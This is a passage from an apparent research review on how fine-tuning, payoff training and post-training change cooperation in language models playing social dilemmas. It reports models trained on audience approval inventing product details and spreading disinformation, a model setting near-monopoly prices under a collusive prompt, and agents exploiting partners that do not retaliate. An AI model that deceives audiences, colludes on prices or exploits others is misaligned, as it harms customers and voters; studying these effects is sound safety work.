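Lu and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned models on this game and two others. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over money that then grows, and a trustee decides whether to return a share. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split, and the responder can accept it or leave both with almost nothing. Each figure below is an average over six sets of payoffs, with 50 sessions for each set.

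| Choice | Original GPT-4o | Payoff maximizer | Moral type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other player defected | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Invests in the Trust Game | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns a share in the Trust Game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts the offer in the Ultimatum Game | 92% | 56% | 49% |

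GPT-4o started as a strong conditional cooperator. People in the experiment that Lu and colleagues copied answered cooperation with cooperation only 31% of the time. After fine-tuning towards selfishness, GPT-4o never cooperated in return when its partner cooperated. This is more convincing evidence of lost cooperation than the self-play result, because GPT-4o clearly cooperated at first and based its choice on what its partner had done.

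Instructions had a much weaker effect than training. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o in its prompt that it was purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates. It no longer did so after training on 400 worked examples of selfish choices. Someone who tested the model only with prompts would have overestimated how firmly its inherited habit of cooperating was fixed.

However, the fine-tuned model did not consistently maximize its payoff. It always cooperated when it moved first, even when its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more points. In one set of payoffs, those beliefs implied an expected 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases in which cooperating first was best. The model may have learned the usual answer, "cooperate first, defect second", as well as or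 instead of the payoff calculation.

The results in the other games support the same conclusion. A selfish trustee would never return money, but the model returned it in 55% of cases, and more often when keeping it was worth more. A selfish responder would accept any offer better than what it would get by rejecting, but the model always rejected the most unequal offer. So the examples removed reciprocity completely in the game they came from but only partly in a related one. Some of the wider disposition remained, though the model had so little training that more might have removed it.

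The moral type followed its principle more closely. It answered cooperation with cooperation every time in five of the six payoff sets, but only 32% of the time in the other. In that set, mutual cooperation paid 45 each, while a lone defector earned 90 and its partner 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, players would average 50 over the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation, so following the universal rule means exploiting the first mover. Training on a moral principle does not always produce cooperation, and an experimenter who counted only cooperative moves would have mistaken this drop for failed training.

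Cooperation is also not always good for outsiders. When Lu and colleagues had the models set prices as two competing firms, customers would have been better off with either fine-tuned model than with the original GPT-4o. With a prompt that hinted at collusion, the original model set the highest prices, close to monopoly level. The payoff maximizer charged less, and the moral type charged least. With a prompt that stressed competition, the payoff maximizer set the price that economic theory predicts for rival firms, and the original model charged more.

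Lu and colleagues call the shifts persistent, and they did find differences in settings far from the training games. But they did not train either model again, so the term refers to persistence across tasks, not through later training. The results for the moral type therefore provide no evidence about what happens when selfish training follows prosocial training.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

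Commercial developers are more likely to train a model on sales than on the Prisoner's Dilemma. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied how this kind of training affects honesty. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

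For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. Training made one pass through 1,024 items per market, which is only 64 updates for rejection fine-tuning, with its batches of 16.

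The audience saw the messages but not the source material, so nobody in the simulation could penalize a claim for being false, and a false claim that made a product more attractive could win votes. The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but the training signal did not depend on whether they did.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference to success.

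| Market and model | Win rate against the original | Kind of harm | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
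| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the elections also increased, from 27% to 30% of messages for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose slightly in both models. The only decrease was in Llama's social media disinformation, which fell under both training methods.

The changes include small made-up details that a reader would find hard to spot. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78.

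El and Zou's abstract makes these results look stronger than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the one with the 14.0% rise had a 5.9-point sales gain. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low starting rate, from about 23 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the checking three times, which measures how consistent the checker is but not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again.

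The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss. Harm also increased in four of the five categories for Llama and in all five for Qwen. Yet success and harm did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts became more accurate and won more followers. Competitive training seems to make models less honest in many cases, though dishonesty does not seem necessary for success.

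The gains in persuasion carried over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the model trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. A seller would have an incentive to do this training and might not notice a few more false claims among a thousand pitches.

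Honesty towards customers differs from cooperation in a social dilemma but is a related prosocial norm, since the model could benefit by breaking it at someone else's expense. Market training weakened this honesty without any explicit reward for lying. El and Zou rewarded approval from an audience that could not check the facts, whereas Jiao and colleagues rewarded the selfish move directly.

### No direct test of the prosocial-then-selfish order

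No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model to cooperate and then trains the same model on its own payoff. Such a test could be built from existing work. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the joint payoff in Trust-and-Split, where it learned to cooperate almost perfectly, and the same software can train it on its own payoff. When they tested these cooperative models against greedy ones, the cooperators earned 17.5 points a round and their opponents earned 50.6. The cooperators' weights stayed fixed in this test, so it doesn't show how they would change if they learned from these games.

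The closest experiment concerns good behaviour other than cooperation. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning at OpenAI to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. These conversations were a small part of the training mixture. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations.

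They then took two models, one with the trait training and one without, and fine-tuned both on inaccurate and harmful medical advice. The model without trait training got much worse at health questions and also behaved worse in unrelated areas. The model with trait training still got worse at health questions, though somewhat less so, and its behaviour in unrelated areas worsened far less.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The model without trait training had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the trait-trained model may have been more stable because of the good traits or because of reinforcement learning in general. In a separate test with harmful prompts, they compared models that had received equal amounts of reinforcement learning, and the trait training did help. But prompts don't change the weights, and Lu and colleagues'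 results show that a habit can withstand a prompt and still be changed by fine-tuning.

The analogous result for cooperation would be a model that learns to defect in the game it trains on but remains fair elsewhere. That would be a partial success for the earlier prosocial training, since Jiao and colleagues found that selfishness spread in a model without such training. But a model may respond differently to repeated rewards for selfish behaviour than to wrong medical advice.

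### Inherited and deliberately trained cooperation

Until someone tests trained cooperation directly, we have to rely on evidence about inherited cooperation. How well that evidence applies to trained cooperation depends on how the two kinds differ.

Deliberate training may make cooperation more durable because it can push the cooperation rate close to 100%, which leaves later reinforcement learning few defections to reward. An idealized learner with one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of defecting, illustrates the effect. If defection always earns more by the same margin, each update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's current probability of defecting. Updates are therefore about 19 times smaller when it cooperates 99% of the time than when it cooperates 75% of the time. A learner that starts at 99% cooperation takes about 22 times as long to reach 50% as one that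 starts at 75%.

The protection is much weaker against supervised fine-tuning, because the training examples already contain the defections. For the same learner, each update is proportional to 1 − *p*, and starting at 99% instead of 75% makes reversal take only about three times as long. Real models have billions of connected parameters, so these ratios are only illustrative, but they are consistent with the finding that 400 examples could remove reciprocity from GPT-4o, which had shown it 98% of the time. For a developer who wants trained cooperation to last, a customer who fine-tunes on a small set of selfish examples is at least as much of a concern as one who trains with a selfish reward.

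Inherited cooperation, on the other hand, may be broader, because a model meets norms of fairness and reciprocity in an enormous range of texts and conversations, while a prosocial training run may consist of one game with two labels. Such a run can produce a narrow habit, as it did in Tennant and colleagues' Gemma model. Later training in a single game might overwrite a narrow habit completely but leave most of a broad one intact. The partial survival of GPT-4o's generosity in the Trust Game is consistent with this, although Jiao and colleagues' findings suggest that narrow payoff training can affect the broader disposition too.

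Cooperation trained on one game can carry over to others. *The Memory Curse* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on examples of reasoning about a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The model then cooperated almost all the time in that game and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose action labels had never appeared in the examples. It also cooperated far more in a game where the cooperative choice had a different label from the one in training. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and programming stayed about the same. This cooperation looks less like a preference for one label, which may make it harder to remove, but testing that would require further training the model to maximize its payoff.

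The KL penalty can favour either inherited or added cooperation, depending on the reference model. Piche and colleagues used the frozen model from before their training, which suits inherited cooperation. If a developer has added cooperation with LoRA and then uses the model without the LoRA weights as the reference, the penalty and the payoff reward both push the model away from the added cooperation. Using the model from after prosocial training as the reference avoids this.

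A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. The experimenter would train one on the joint payoff and give the other an equal amount of training unrelated to cooperation, then train each on its own payoff and record how long it takes to reach reversal. The copies would probably begin this last stage with different rates of cooperation, so a second version of the experiment should stop the joint-payoff training early enough to make the rates equal. If the copy trained to cooperate still took longer to reverse, a higher starting rate could not be the reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each training run takes about six hours of computing, so one processor could complete several repetitions in a week.

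## Self-interested training against partners who reciprocate

Payoff training made models greedy when they played copies that were becoming greedy too, and it taught Qwen2.5-7B to exploit partners that kept trusting it. In both settings, defection was the model's best reply to its partner. Against a partner that answers defection with defection, the same selfish reward can favour cooperation if it includes payoffs from later rounds.

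### When cooperation is the best reply to Tit-for-tat

Let the discount *d* be the present value of a point earned one round later. If players have no other reason to prefer early points, *d* is the chance that the game continues for another round. Suppose, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, that players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

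Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move. In a game with no fixed end, a player facing it therefore needs to compare just three plans: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating. The alternator defects for 5 points, then accepts 0 to win back Tit-for-tat's cooperation, and repeats. The discounted totals are:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Always defect: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)
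- Alternate: 5 + 0 + 5*d*² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − *d*²)

Cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating if 3(1 + *d*) ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 2/3. If *d* is between 1/2 and 2/3, a selfish player would therefore avoid constant defection but still exploit Tit-for-tat every other round.

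| Discount | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

In Tennant and colleagues' game, a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, so the two conditions become 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d* and 3(1 + *d*) ≥ 4. Both hold when *d* is at least 1/3, so cooperation requires half as much patience as it does when a lone defector earns 5.

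Tennant and colleagues' training apparently scored each move only on its own round, which amounts to setting *d* to zero. Cooperating then scores no better than defecting, even against a partner who reciprocates.

Defecting against a partner that cooperates unconditionally earns 5 points in every round, while cooperating earns 3, so defecting is the better strategy at any discount on future points. Hsing and colleagues trained their agents to keep cooperating even after betrayal, which would make them this kind of partner. Training a model to maximize its own payoff against them would therefore teach it to defect.

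### How Advantage Alignment trains a model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues trained reciprocating language models with a method called Advantage Alignment. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) developed the method for small neural networks. It still trains a model to increase its own return, but accounts for how the model's behaviour affects what its partner learns to do.

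The method assumes that the partner learns to maximize its own return and chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. If a model can change the partner's return from an action, it can therefore change how often the partner takes it.

Suppose the partner makes a move that leaves the model better off than usual. The partner's gain from that move depends partly on how the model responds in later rounds. If the response benefits the partner, the partner learns to make such moves more often. After a move that harms the model, the model gains by responding in a way that lowers the partner's score.

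Ordinary policy-gradient training weights whatever the model did in round *t* by its own advantage, *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight = *A*¹ₜ + *βγA*²ₜ × (*γA*¹ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

Here *A*²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, *γ* is the discount used in training, and *β* sets the strength of the added term. The bracket measures how well earlier rounds went for the model and gives recent rounds the most weight. The effect depends on the signs of the bracket and the partner's advantage.

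| Earlier rounds, for the model | Partner does better than usual now | Partner does worse than usual now |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| Went badly | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

For example, suppose the bracket equals 2, the partner's advantage is 3, and the model's own advantage from cooperating is −1. With *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, the values for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 2 = 2.7. The total weight is then −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, so training reinforces a cooperative move that ordinary payoff training would have discouraged. If earlier rounds had gone badly and the bracket were −2, the total weight would be −3.7, and training would discourage cooperation more than ordinary payoff training does.

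If the strength *β* is too small, the model becomes greedy, as in ordinary payoff training. Piche and colleagues found that if it is too large, models can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. For each game, they used the smallest value that reliably prevented greed.

The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A developer has these rewards in a simulation but usually wouldn't have them for another company's agent.

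Piche and colleagues again used earlier versions of the model as partners in half the games. These partners had not prevented greed on their own. With Advantage Alignment, however, removing them lowered the average payoff in Split No-Comm, the game of dividing hats, books and balls, from 111 points to 83, the level of greedy play. Removing them made little difference in the other two games.

### How the trained agents played

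In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned something close to Tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator, and they lost only the opening round to a constant defector. In one recorded game, the partner defected in round 2, the agent retaliated in round 3, and both were cooperating again by round 4. Telling an untrained model to play Tit-for-tat also worked in this game, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the two negotiation games.

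In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged 109.8 points against each other, about 86% of the 127.5 that full cooperation earns. Two greedy players get 65% of that maximum, so the agents closed about 61% of the gap between greed and full cooperation.

The average also combines successful and failed runs. Six of the eight seeds reached cooperation and two ended at the greedy level, which implies that the successful agents averaged roughly 119 points. Trust-and-Split, the coin game with messages, also had two greedy seeds out of eight. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing numerical mismatch between the software that generated the text and the software that trained the models on it, after which the models' language degraded. All three attempts to train Olmo3 7B with the settings chosen for Qwen ended in malformed output. The method can therefore produce reciprocity in a language model,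 but not yet reliably.

### Training new agents against a reciprocator

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to maximize only their own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The same kind of training had taught a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, but against the reciprocating partner the new agents learned to cooperate because acting greedily no longer earned them more.

This is the clearest evidence that self-interested training need not lead to selfish behaviour. The learner's reward was the same in both experiments, and the partner's behaviour changed the outcome. The result is an average over eight seeds. If the eight fixed partners included the two that had become greedy, the new agents paired with those two would have had no reason to cooperate, and the average would understate how well the other new agents did.

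The experiment doesn't test whether trained cooperation lasts, because it didn't start with models that already cooperated. The new agents were probably not very cooperative at first, since untrained Qwen models earn about as little in Trust-and-Split as greedy ones. They learned to cooperate under a selfish reward. It is reasonable to expect the same reward to preserve existing cooperation, but a model trained to cooperate unconditionally might stop retaliating and so let others exploit it.

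Another gap is that the reciprocating agent's weights stayed fixed, whereas two companies whose agents deal with each other may both keep updating them. The new agent might learn to cooperate whatever its partner does, since that is enough to succeed against Tit-for-tat. If the reciprocator then trained to maximize its own payoff against this agent, it would do better by defecting.

### When every player keeps learning

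Mathematical work on simpler learners suggests that this is a real danger. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses players that remember one round, learn from their own payoffs and occasionally try a random move. Tit-for-tat is not stable among such learners. When two Tit-for-tat players fall into a cycle of retaliation, either can do better by forgiving the other, so a sufficiently patient learner moves towards unconditional cooperation. For the 4, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, this requires a discount factor above 1/3, the same threshold as before.

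A more stable alternative is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that self-interested learners can find this strategy even if they start by always defecting, provided their initial estimates of future rewards are high enough. But its stability depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is stable at discount factors above 1/2. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is never stable, because a defector gets 5 points and then 1, while a cooperator gets 3 and then 3. The totals are equal, but discounting favors the defector, who gets more of the points early. Language models can see the whole game and could punish for longer, so this limit may not apply to them.

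Cooperation can also survive selfish training because learners rarely try defecting. Geng and colleagues show that even in a one-round game, where defection always earns more, learners that start with high expectations of cooperation can keep cooperating if they explore too little, and that more exploration removes this effect. Similarly, a language model that still cooperates after payoff training may have tried defection too rarely to learn that it earns more.

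Training with a wide range of partners may help self-interested models learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on their own payoff in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it faced. Across ten random seeds, the models came to cooperate with each other while all of them kept learning. When the researchers removed the random programs or told the models which kind of partner they faced, the models learned to defect.

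Weis and colleagues attribute this to the models' attempts to extort each other. A model that adapts to its partner within a game is open to extortion, in which the partner makes cooperation the model's best available reply while keeping most of the gains. When both models try this, they push each other towards cooperation. Random strategies may provide variety that the earlier copies of the same model used in Piche and colleagues' training don't.

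Extortion also means that the cooperation rate can be high even when the relationship is unfair. A model may look cooperative when its partner has steered it into exploitable play, as in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

### Selfish and fairness-based learning rules

Cooperation may also last if just one of the players keeps a social goal. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players whose strategies set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner repeatedly tried a small change to its strategy and kept it if its own payoff rose. A fairness-based learner tended to keep changes that raised the pair's total when the two payoffs were close, and changes that narrowed the gap when the payoffs were far apart.

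With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When a fairness-based learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated. The fairness-based learner could also lead a pair out of mutual defection, which two selfish learners never escaped. It began by cooperating occasionally, then made its cooperation depend on its partner's, until the selfish partner earned more by cooperating too. The learner needed both fairness and the total payoff as goals. With only the total as its goal, it was exploited, and with only fairness, it often ended up with equal but low payoffs.

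These pairs tended to end up where neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone. If the fairness-based learner switched to selfish learning at that point, no small change to its strategy would raise its payoff, so cooperation should persist. In theory, then, cooperation from prosocial training could survive later training for payoff, though McAvoy and colleagues did not simulate the switch. This prediction also assumes that the players don't keep making random moves, which destabilize Tit-for-tat in Geng and colleagues' analysis.

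Which learning rule won also depended on how long players learned before judging it. When McAvoy and colleagues let more successful rules spread, selfish learning won if players judged their rule after fewer than about 20 steps, and the fairness-based rule won if they judged it after about 60. A developer who compares training rewards on early results could therefore discard the one that would have produced higher payoffs in the end.

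### Strategy or disposition

A model trained this way may have learned only that cooperation increases its own reward. If so, it should stop cooperating when its partner cannot retaliate or when it has information that the game is about to end.

The behaviour of the Advantage Alignment agents supports this objection. Against unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm, they scored 134 points a round and their partners scored 103. The agents took advantage of partners who did not punish them, whereas agents with a general tendency to treat others fairly would have treated these partners fairly too.

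Cooperation that stops when the partner stops is weaker evidence for the objection, because all conditional cooperators do this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 released models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and under 5% of the time after its partner defected. Behavior in the final round of a game with a known end is more revealing. In round ten of ten, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed above 54% through round nine, dropped to zero. Affonso notes that the Claude models may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. The frontier models also played each condition only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

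If the end of a game is hidden, a high cooperation rate cannot separate the two explanations, because conditional cooperation can be in a player's own interest. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), for example, reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% in 15-round games whose length the models did not know. Varying the chance of another round is more informative. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model switched to constant defection when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, while an OpenAI model became more forgiving as that chance rose from 10% to 25%. A 75% chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.25, which is too low for a self-interested player to gain by cooperating with Tit-for-tat under either set of payoffs.

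A payoff-trained model might still cooperate more than its incentives justify. All of Piche and colleagues' training games lasted ten rounds, so a perfect maximizer would have learned to take everything in the tenth. Yet they found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, which suggests that their agents made little use of the known ending. A model that has met only reciprocating partners may simply learn to cooperate, and keep doing so where defection would earn more. One could test this by giving the new agents a partner that never retaliates, first with the agents' weights fixed and then with payoff training resumed. If they cooperated at first but soon learned to exploit this partner, they had a real habit of cooperating, but it needed reciprocating partners to last.

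## Cooperation in released models before and after post-training

Some developers publish a model at several points in its training, so researchers can measure how much it cooperates before and after each stage. This evidence is observational, because the developers were training their models to follow instructions, hold conversations or solve problems, and nobody varied the training to test its effect on cooperation. But unlike the payoff experiments, these comparisons cover the kind of training that released models go through.

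### Seven model families at three stages

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested three versions from each family: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. For this further training, four families used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Two used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and one used reinforcement learning on mathematics.

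Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told the model to maximize its long-run points. Each copy could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

In the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, a longer record mostly lowered cooperation. The average fall was about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the third stage. The supervised stage accounts for about 7 of the 10 extra points, and the remaining 3 could be chance. In six of the seven model families, all except InternLM2, cooperation fell more in both later versions than in the base model.

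Cooperation rates also differed. In the public goods game, each of three or five players keeps one point or contributes it to a pot. Each contributed point returns between 0.4 and 0.8 points to every player, so contributing loses the player points but increases the group's total. In the donation game, each of three players can give up points so that the other two together gain between 1.1 and 2.4 times as many. The table shows the average cooperation rate with forty rounds visible.

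| Game and payoff | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 0.8 returned to each player | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Public goods, 0.4 returned to each player | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
| Donation, others gain 2.4 times the cost | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Donation, others gain 1.1 times the cost | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

### Whether the base models were really cooperating

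The base models donated just as often when the others gained 2.4 times the cost as when they gained 1.1 times. Someone who understood the game and cared about the others would probably donate more often in the first case, so the table may not show that base models are generous and that post-training makes them selfish.

The averages also combine very different models. The next table gives each family's cooperation rate at the three stages, in order, averaged over four payoff settings.

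| Family | Public goods | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% → 38% → 36% | 100% → 10% → 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% → 36% → 4% | 96% → 9% → 4% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | 98% → 38% → 30% | 89% → 14% → 6% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 48% → 54% → 89% | 48% → 27% → 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% → 39% → 46% | 42% → 31% → 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3) | 16% → 53% → 41% | 1% → 4% → 3% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% → 7% → 13% | 2% → 0% → 1% |

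The average contribution to public goods fell by 21 points between the first stage and the last, but only because contributions in three model families fell by 64 to 95 points. Contributions in the other four families ended slightly or well above those of their base models.

In those three families, the base models cooperated almost all the time, but this may have little to do with a preference for cooperation. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action more than 99% of the time in five different games, no matter how much cooperating reduced its payoff. But it did the opposite in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense, so high claims are the cooperative ones. SmolLM2's claims averaged 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that always picked the first option would produce both results if the prompts listed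 the cooperative action and the lowest claim first.

InternLM2's base model cooperated between 35% and 46% of the time in the same five games and barely responded to the payoffs, which looks close to random choice. OLMo's and Nemotron's base models show more signs of understanding the rules. In a game where one volunteer is enough, OLMo's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose. Both models nearly always joined a project that paid off if enough others joined, but they almost never donated, so the base models that seemed to understand the games best were also the least generous.

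Zephyr's donation rate fell from about half to 15%, so it had learned to choose against donating. But if the original rate came from near-random choice, Zephyr had no cooperative disposition for training to remove.

The effect of a longer record is better supported, because it also appears in the two families whose base models responded to the payoffs. With more history visible, OLMo's cooperation rose by 2 points in the base model but fell by 14 after supervised fine-tuning and by 9 after DPO. Nemotron's fell by 6, 11 and 20 points at the three stages. The comparison is less informative for SmolLM2, because a model that always picks the same option cannot react to a record of past play. Part of the larger fall after training may therefore only show that the model had begun to respond to the record.

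### Giving different versions the same history

In self-play, the partner changes along with the model, so if the model becomes slightly more ready to retaliate, the cooperation rate can fall much further than that change would suggest. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave different model versions the same records of past play and asked each for a single decision.

One of these tests gave both versions of the models the same records from real public goods games. When another round was likely, the supervised versions contributed 42% of the time on average, and the versions after the third stage contributed 41%. Hiding the records raised contributions by 16 percentage points for the supervised versions and 22 for the later ones.

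The records still lowered average contributions by 16 and 12 points when the prompt said that this was the last round, although the effect varied greatly between families. A reaction in the last round can't influence the others, so the models were apparently responding to past conduct for its own sake, or out of habit, rather than calculating the consequences. This test left out the base models, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning, where most of the change occurred, altered how a model reacts to a given record.

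A second test included the base models and used invented records of play, such as one in which everybody had cooperated and one in which nobody had. It compared a prompt announcing the last round with one giving a 99% chance of another round. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, models showed more restraint when another round was likely, by 6 points for base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after the third stage. Post-training had therefore made cooperation in that game depend more on the prospect of future rounds, as one would expect of a strategic player. In the public goods game, the change of prompt made little difference at any stage.

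Averaged over all three stages, the models donated in 64% of decisions based on invented records when more rounds were likely, but in only about 26% of self-play rounds. The records that the models create for each other may therefore explain much of the low cooperation in self-play. However, the self-play prompts asked for a reason before each choice, while the test with invented records asked only for the action, and that difference can also have a large effect.

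A test without any history can also mislead. In single decisions, the versions after the third stage contributed 9 points more to public goods than the supervised versions, but in repeated play they contributed 1 point less. In the volunteering game, they were 3 points ahead in single decisions but 7 points behind in repeated play, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven families. A developer who tested only single decisions would conclude that preference and reward training had made these models more cooperative.

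### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

*The Memory Curse*, an earlier paper from the same group, examined this effect in seven post-trained models that were larger or more widely used. Copies of a model played four games for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. The paper counts a decline in cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds visible and 21% with 80. The count also includes much smaller declines, such as Mistral-7B's from 38% to 35% in the Trust Game, because it covers every combination that did not stay at or above 95%.

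Six of the seven models contributed to public goods at most 11% of the time when they had no record of past rounds, and most contributed far more often when they could see two.

Three further experiments help explain the decline. In one, which used the Trust Game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, without changing the record's length. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the record mattered more than its length.

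Copies of the same model also played each other while seeing different numbers of past rounds. The Llama-4-Scout copy that saw two rounds cooperated 28 points more than the copy that saw 80. Both had the same weights and played in the same games, so differences in training or partner can't explain the gap.

Removing the instruction to reason before choosing often reduced the decline. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its choice, but 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. This gap comes from the game where reasoning made the most difference for that model, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a prompt can change a cooperation rate as much as a whole stage of training appears to. Studies of durability should therefore use the same record length and answer format before and after the later training.

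Each of these games kept the same partners throughout. Liu and colleagues based part of their prompts on *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares repetition with reputation, mediation and contracts as ways of sustaining cooperation. According to *The Memory Curse*, *CoopEval* found that cooperation holds up less well when partners change between rounds, as they often would in a market.

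### Different providers and generations

Comparing a model with a newer release is less controlled than comparing it with a later checkpoint, because the developer may have changed everything from the pretraining data onwards. Affonso tested 25 released models on ten cooperation games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The models performed much more alike in coordination games and tests of strategic reasoning, so general strategic skill does not explain the range.

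Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8% to 57%. However, the newer OpenAI models also tend to be smaller. The table shows each product line separately. Its last column gives the cooperation rate after the partner had just cooperated, which depends less on how often each model's partners defected.

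| Product line | Versions, oldest first | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 50%, 39%, 6% | 67%, 63%, 11% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 15%, 2% | 35%, 2% |
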